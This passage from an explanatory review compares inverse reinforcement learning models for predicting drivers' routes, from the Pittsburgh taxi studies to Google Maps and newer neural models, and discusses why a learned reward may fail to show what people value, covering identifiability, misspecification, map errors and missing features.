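| Limited horizon | 45.52 | 49.26 | 50.30 |

With linear rewards like those in the first taxi paper, MaxEnt and the action-based model were effectively tied, differing by about 100 trips out of 360,000. MaxEnt's one-point lead in Pittsburgh therefore didn't reappear in a test with almost 50 times as many trips. With the same linear rewards, the action-based model had a better average negative log probability for car trips, 3.93 against 4.44 for MaxEnt (lower is better). With the richest rewards, MaxEnt did slightly better for cars, but the action-based model did better for mopeds and scooters, predicting 55.46% of routes against 54.90%.

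The choice of reward affected accuracy much more than the choice between these two methods. Giving each road its own value raised MaxEnt's accuracy by four points, which supports the second taxi paper's decision to do the same. A neural network without those values raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The limited-horizon method considers all possible routes for a fixed number of steps, then assumes the driver takes the best route from there. It is the same as the older action-based model when the horizon is one step, and the same as MaxEnt when the horizon is unlimited. A horizon of 10 steps gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. The researchers suggest that drivers may also weigh nearby options carefully and approximate the rest. But the accuracy gain over MaxEnt is only 0.23 points (p = 0.051), which is weak evidence about how drivers think. The faster training is a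 better reason to use the method.

Google's version of MaxEnt also differs from the one in the first taxi paper. According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the 2008 approach reranked about five candidate routes, and Google rejected this design because such a short list often omitted the route people took. Ziebart and colleagues mention a restricted class of routes for training but don't say how many it contained.

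The Google study is strong evidence that learned rewards can predict routes better than a travel-time model, even one that engineers have tuned by hand. It doesn't show whether the Pittsburgh scores were accurate. A 49.58% exact match is not worse than a 61.0% match at the 90% level, because the exact standard is stricter. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, some of whom were presumably following its directions, so the model may partly have learned to predict Google's earlier recommendations.

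### Newer route choice models

Recent transport studies usually compare their models with recursive logit, which gives the same route probabilities as MaxEnt on an ordinary road network. In *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models*, Ma and Seo (2025) used 547,222 trajectories from Tokyo on a simplified network of 1,026 major road links. They trained the models on three weekdays, tuned them on a fourth and tested them on a fifth. Their model keeps recursive logit's four-weight reward and adds a correction from a graph neural network, which passes information between connected roads.

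The average probability of the route a driver took rose from 0.526 with plain recursive logit to 0.761 with the correction. The similarity between predicted and actual sequences of roads, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.713 to 0.853. A simpler correction, which only lets options at the same junction affect one another, did almost as well, at 0.756 and 0.852, so most of the improvement came from these local interactions rather than the more elaborate network. The correction also made the reward harder to interpret, because the plain model's small preference for faster roads disappeared.

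Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, report an even larger improvement on 131,792 trips in Seoul. Their neural network gives each road a penalty for how unappealing it seems to a particular driver on a particular trip, then predicts the route with the lowest total penalty. They measured overlap as the number of links shared by the predicted and actual routes, divided by the number appearing in either. The new model scored 0.666, compared with 0.422 for recursive logit and 0.445 for a newer IRL method with a neural reward.

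The scoring favored the two older methods. For each trip, Kim and colleagues drew 30 random routes from each of them and counted only the one closest to the real route, but they scored their own model on a single route. The Pittsburgh and Google researchers, however, tested MaxEnt by finding the route with the highest learned reward, not by drawing routes at random. A model that gives some probability to many detours may do well on that test even if its random routes are poor. The new model also used more information, including land use around each trip's endpoints and the driver's past speeds and accelerations.

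Removing the personal information reduced the overlap in Seoul only from 0.666 to 0.660. Removing the part of the training objective that keeps perceived costs close to measured travel times reduced it to 0.505. Travel time alone predicts routes poorly, but it seems to be a very useful starting point for learning the other costs.

Nearly all the results above come from testing models on the road network they were trained on. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, models trained on one region did worse when tested on others, although Ziebart and colleagues had suggested in 2008 that learned preferences should carry over to unfamiliar networks. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues still describe the evidence for transfer across networks as limited. Ma and Seo tested destinations absent from the training data. Their corrected models still beat recursive logit,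 although predictions were generally less accurate than in the ordinary test. The corrected models can also represent a closed road by removing it from the network, but they can't handle a new road because they have learned no corrections for it.

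## Whether a reward that predicts behavior shows what people value

A learned reward that works on one road network and does worse on another may reflect local circumstances as well as what drivers want. Telling the two apart matters for value learning, which aims to have AI systems learn what people want instead of giving them a fixed objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, present IRL as one way to do this. They cite the 2008 taxi paper and say that maximum entropy methods have mostly replaced margin-based ones.

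### What later methods share with the taxi model

The later models closest to the taxi model keep its formula but change the reward. In 2015 Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* builds on their version, which it calls Deep MaxEnt. For each road, the program compares how often drivers used it with how often the model predicted they would, then adjusts the network to raise the reward of roads that drivers used more than predicted. With a weighted sum of features, this is the same as matching feature counts.

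A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a program can't add up all its possible paths as it can on a road map. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the total from a sample of paths. In adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, one neural network generates behavior, and a second network, which supplies the reward, learns to tell it apart from real behavior. In *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025), Liang, Wang and colleagues describe a progression from the 2008 taxi model through deep versions to adversarial IRL, which they apply to travel surveys.

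A similar formula doesn't always mean a shared origin. To train a language model from human preferences, developers ask people to choose between two answers and fit a reward with the rule

P(first answer) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the MaxEnt formula with two options, but it is much older than the taxi papers. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version for paired comparisons in 1952, and Duncan Luce developed a general theory of such choices in 1959.

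Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model demonstrations and comparisons in the same way. They treat each thing a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. Each option corresponds to a robot behavior, and the person chooses it with probability proportional to exp(β × reward of that behavior), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

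| What the person does | The options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The demonstrated route |
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The preferred route |
| Switches a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying put, instead of carrying on |
| Writes a reward for a robot | Other rewards they could have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |

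The last row is inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. It treats a programmer's written reward as evidence of what the programmer wants, because a reward that works well in training may fail in situations the programmer didn't foresee.

### The argument from prediction to value

Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors. They wanted a utility function that could both predict routes and recommend them. A good recommendation depends on what the driver wants, so recommending routes requires more than predicting them accurately.

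To treat the learned reward as a measure of what people value, one has to assume that:

- people choose better options exponentially more often;
- the features include what they care about;
- the data single out one reward;
- what people choose is what they value.

The route predictions can be good even if some of these assumptions are false. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a driver's exact weights an ill-posed problem. The guarantee of equal average reward doesn't help identify those weights, because it holds whatever the true weights are.

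Some later researchers treat the reward as a measure of value. Liang and colleagues trained their model on records of people's daily activities in Singapore and describe the learned reward as "a direct quantifiable measure of utility".

### Systematic mistakes

Jeon and colleagues argue for the exponential rule by supposing that an observer knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best option. The highest-entropy distribution that fits this average is exponential, and a larger average shortfall gives a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the rule when nothing else is known about the person's mistakes.

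But psychologists know a lot about people's mistakes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point to evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, and that they are often sensitive to risk. They also cite a study that found detectable differences between human behavior and the behavior that the standard models generate.

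The exponential rule can handle a driver who sometimes picks a worse road at random, but it has more trouble with one who always underestimates the traffic on Main Street and so keeps choosing it. The model will treat the repeated mistake as a preference and lower its estimate of how much the driver dislikes streets.

Learning a person's reward and mistakes together takes more than observing their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior, mistakes included. They prove that behavior alone can't separate the two, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

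Suppose a driver always takes the interstate. The driver may dislike streets and plan well, may love streets and reliably choose the route they like least, or may have no preferences and behave this way whatever the reward. All three explanations predict the same trips, so observing more trips can't show which one is correct.

The taxi model has the same problem. If we reverse the sign of every weight and assume that people choose worse routes exponentially more often, every trip keeps the same probability, so none of the Pittsburgh scores would change.

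Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the driver who loves streets and plans backward is about as simple as the sensible driver. The driver with no preferences is close to the simplest explanation, because every explanation must contain enough information to produce the behavior, and this one contains almost nothing else.

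They also argue, less formally, that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They acknowledge that their results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

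People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they call normative assumptions. The exponential rule is one such assumption, and it rules out the backward driver from the start. It is a sensible assumption about taxi drivers, but the evidence for it has to come from outside their GPS traces.

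### Different rewards with the same routes

Even if the exponential rule is exactly right, several rewards can fit the routes equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this can be true even with unlimited data.

One reason is a change to the reward called potential shaping. Give every place on the map a number φ, and add φ(next place) − φ(current place) to the reward for each step. On a route from A through B and C to the hotel, the additions are

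[φ(B) − φ(A)] + [φ(C) − φ(B)] + [φ(hotel) − φ(C)] = φ(hotel) − φ(A)

Every route from A to the hotel gains the same amount of reward. In the MaxEnt formula, this multiplies exp(reward) and Z by the same factor, so no route's probability changes. The same is true for every other pair of endpoints, so observing trips all over the city doesn't help distinguish the original reward from the changed one.

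In the invented network, Main Street costs 4, and either street from the fork to the hotel costs 6. Setting φ to 3 at the fork and zero everywhere else changes these costs to 1 and 9. The total for either route is still 10, but the driver now appears to mind Main Street very little and to strongly dislike the streets that follow it.

The difference matters if the network changes. Suppose the city builds a third street from the fork to the hotel, and drivers find that it costs 7 on the original scale. With the original costs, 16% of hotel-bound drivers at the fork would use it. If a planner added the street to the altered model at a cost of 7, the model would predict 79%.

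Limiting the features can prevent this. If all these streets are of the same type, the first taxi model must assign them the same cost per mile, so it can't produce the altered costs. The separate road weights in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* could produce them, although the penalty on large weights discourages this. But limiting the features works only if the remaining ones cover what drivers care about.

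The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. If one route is better than another by 1 and β is 1, a driver choosing between them takes the better one 73% of the time. The same is true if the difference is 2 and β is 0.5. So the same choices could come from a driver who cares a little and chooses carefully or from one who cares more and chooses less carefully. This doesn't affect the ratios between weights, but the weights can't show whether one driver cares more about left turns than another does.

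These ambiguities do little harm as long as the network stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that if people follow the maximum causal entropy model exactly, the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds even if the observer assumes the wrong noise level. On a road map, this model is the same as MaxEnt, so the result applies there too. The main difficulty is that drivers may not follow the model exactly.

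### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistaken assumptions about behavior still lead to a usable reward. A method that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no error. The action-based model learns a reward with the correct best policy as long as people give every action some probability and the best action the highest. The maximum causal entropy model is guaranteed to learn a reward that ranks policies correctly only if the noise level is the sole error.

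The action-based model therefore has a better guarantee of finding the best route, although it predicted routes in Pittsburgh slightly less well than MaxEnt did. However, a driver who regularly takes a worse turn out of habit would violate even its weaker condition.

The 2024 sensitivity paper measures how large the errors can be. It defines a distance between two rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In any model where behavior changes smoothly with the reward, two people can behave almost identically while their rewards are nearly the maximum distance apart. For example, a driver who slightly prefers the interstate and one who slightly prefers Main Street both split their trips almost evenly between the two roads but rank them in opposite orders.

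An observer can't tell whether a driver has a weak preference or is careless, because the scale of the reward can't be separated from noise in the driver's choices. A mistake about the preference would seem to matter very little if the preference were weak, but the observer can't assume that it is.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. A potential-shaping term that has no effect on behavior at one discount rate does affect it at another, and it can be as large as we like. The taxi model doesn't discount, so this could be a problem if drivers care more about the first few minutes of a trip than the last few.

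These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of them. A model with 22 weights for the whole city has little room for large hidden terms, so the result is more worrying for models that give each road its own value. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behavior caused large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. This suggests that improving a model of human mistakes is useful even if the model remains imperfect.

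### Fares, passengers and the law

The features in the first taxi paper leave out the fare, the passenger's wishes and whether there is a passenger. Suppose a driver earns $2 a mile. In the invented network, the interstate route is 10 miles long and takes 10 minutes, while the route via Market Street is 4 miles long and takes 8 minutes. Taking the interstate earns the driver an extra $12 for two more minutes of work. If drivers often take it for the extra money, the model will learn a preference for interstates.

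The model could then predict other taxi trips very well. But if the company switched to a flat fare, the model would still predict the interstate, even though drivers would have a reason to take Market Street. Its routes would also be poor recommendations for a private driver, who pays for the fuel and doesn't collect a fare. In other cases the passenger may insist on the quicker route, and the reward will then partly reflect what passengers want.

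Legal restrictions cause a similar problem. Drivers will almost never make a left turn that the law forbids. If the map doesn't record the ban, the first taxi model would increase its estimate of how much drivers dislike left turns throughout Pittsburgh, because it has one weight for all ordinary left turns. Tran and colleagues recommend representing road connections and legal bans as limits on what a traveler can do, separately from the reward. They point out that a driver who avoids a toll road may be sensitive to the price, but may also have a deadline at a school or not know about the road. A gap in the GPS record could also make it look as if the driver avoided the road when they didn't.

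Adding features would help with the fare and the missing ban, but people can also choose things they don't value. Tran and colleagues note that an apparent preference for staying home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport. In the Singapore model, Liang and colleagues describe each moment of the day by the time, the current activity and its duration, the number of activities so far and the time since leaving home. The reward also depends on personal characteristics such as age and income. If someone stays home because they can't afford childcare, the model may correctly predict that they will stay home tomorrow, but that wouldn't mean they enjoy staying home more than going out.

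### A gate in Nottingham

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a large learned reward that came from a map error and had nothing to do with taste. A road in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed. Because of the gate, Google's map data wrongly marked the road as private property, and the routing system gave it a large penalty. Drivers kept using the road instead of a long, narrow detour, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for it.

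The adjustment cancels a mistaken penalty on this road, so reading it as a preference would wrongly suggest that people in Nottingham are unusually fond of the road. The total reward, which is the sum of the penalty and the adjustment, may be a reasonable estimate of what drivers think of the road.

In Spokane, Washington, even the total would be misleading. The map showed a road as open to cars although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative reward for that segment. Drivers may have avoided the road only because of the posts. If the city removed them, drivers might start using the road immediately, but the model would keep avoiding it until retrained.

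The Google researchers found the Spokane example, and a similar one in Syracuse, New York, by looking for the largest adjustments to individual roads in each region. The strongest apparent preferences in those places were therefore corrections to the map. These corrections are useful for navigation because the model recommends the right road whatever the reason for the adjustment. The researchers also acknowledge that noisy and suboptimal routes in the data will lead the model to learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer.

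### Using more than observed routes

One response to these problems is to learn how people make mistakes. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the model of behavior and the reward in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a version that starts by assuming people are roughly rational and then adapts to their systematic errors. This version avoids their impossibility result because the initial assumption of rough rationality is itself normative.

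Another response is to ask people what they would choose. In the invented network, the trip from the station to the fork costs 1 under the altered costs instead of 4. Drivers' routes between fixed endpoints can't reveal this change, but a driver could say whether they would rather make that trip or a different one that costs 2. A taxi driver could also say which of two routes they would take if the fare were the same.

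Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that responses are independent of one another once the reward is known. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons later became more useful for refining the reward. However, the method applies the exponential rule to every response, so a bias in both driving and answers to questions could distort the result. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

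Tran and colleagues say that predicting held-out trips isn't enough to show that a model has recovered people's preferences, and that showing this requires interventions or data generated from a known reward. In Pittsburgh, researchers could have fitted the model before a fare change or the opening of a new road and checked its predictions afterward. Accurate predictions would be much better evidence that the reward reflects stable preferences, although they still wouldn't distinguish what drivers want from what their passengers or employers want.

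Many uses of a learned reward don't require knowing what people value. A device that warns drivers about a traffic jam only needs to predict their route, whether they take the interstate because they like it or because they have a paying passenger.
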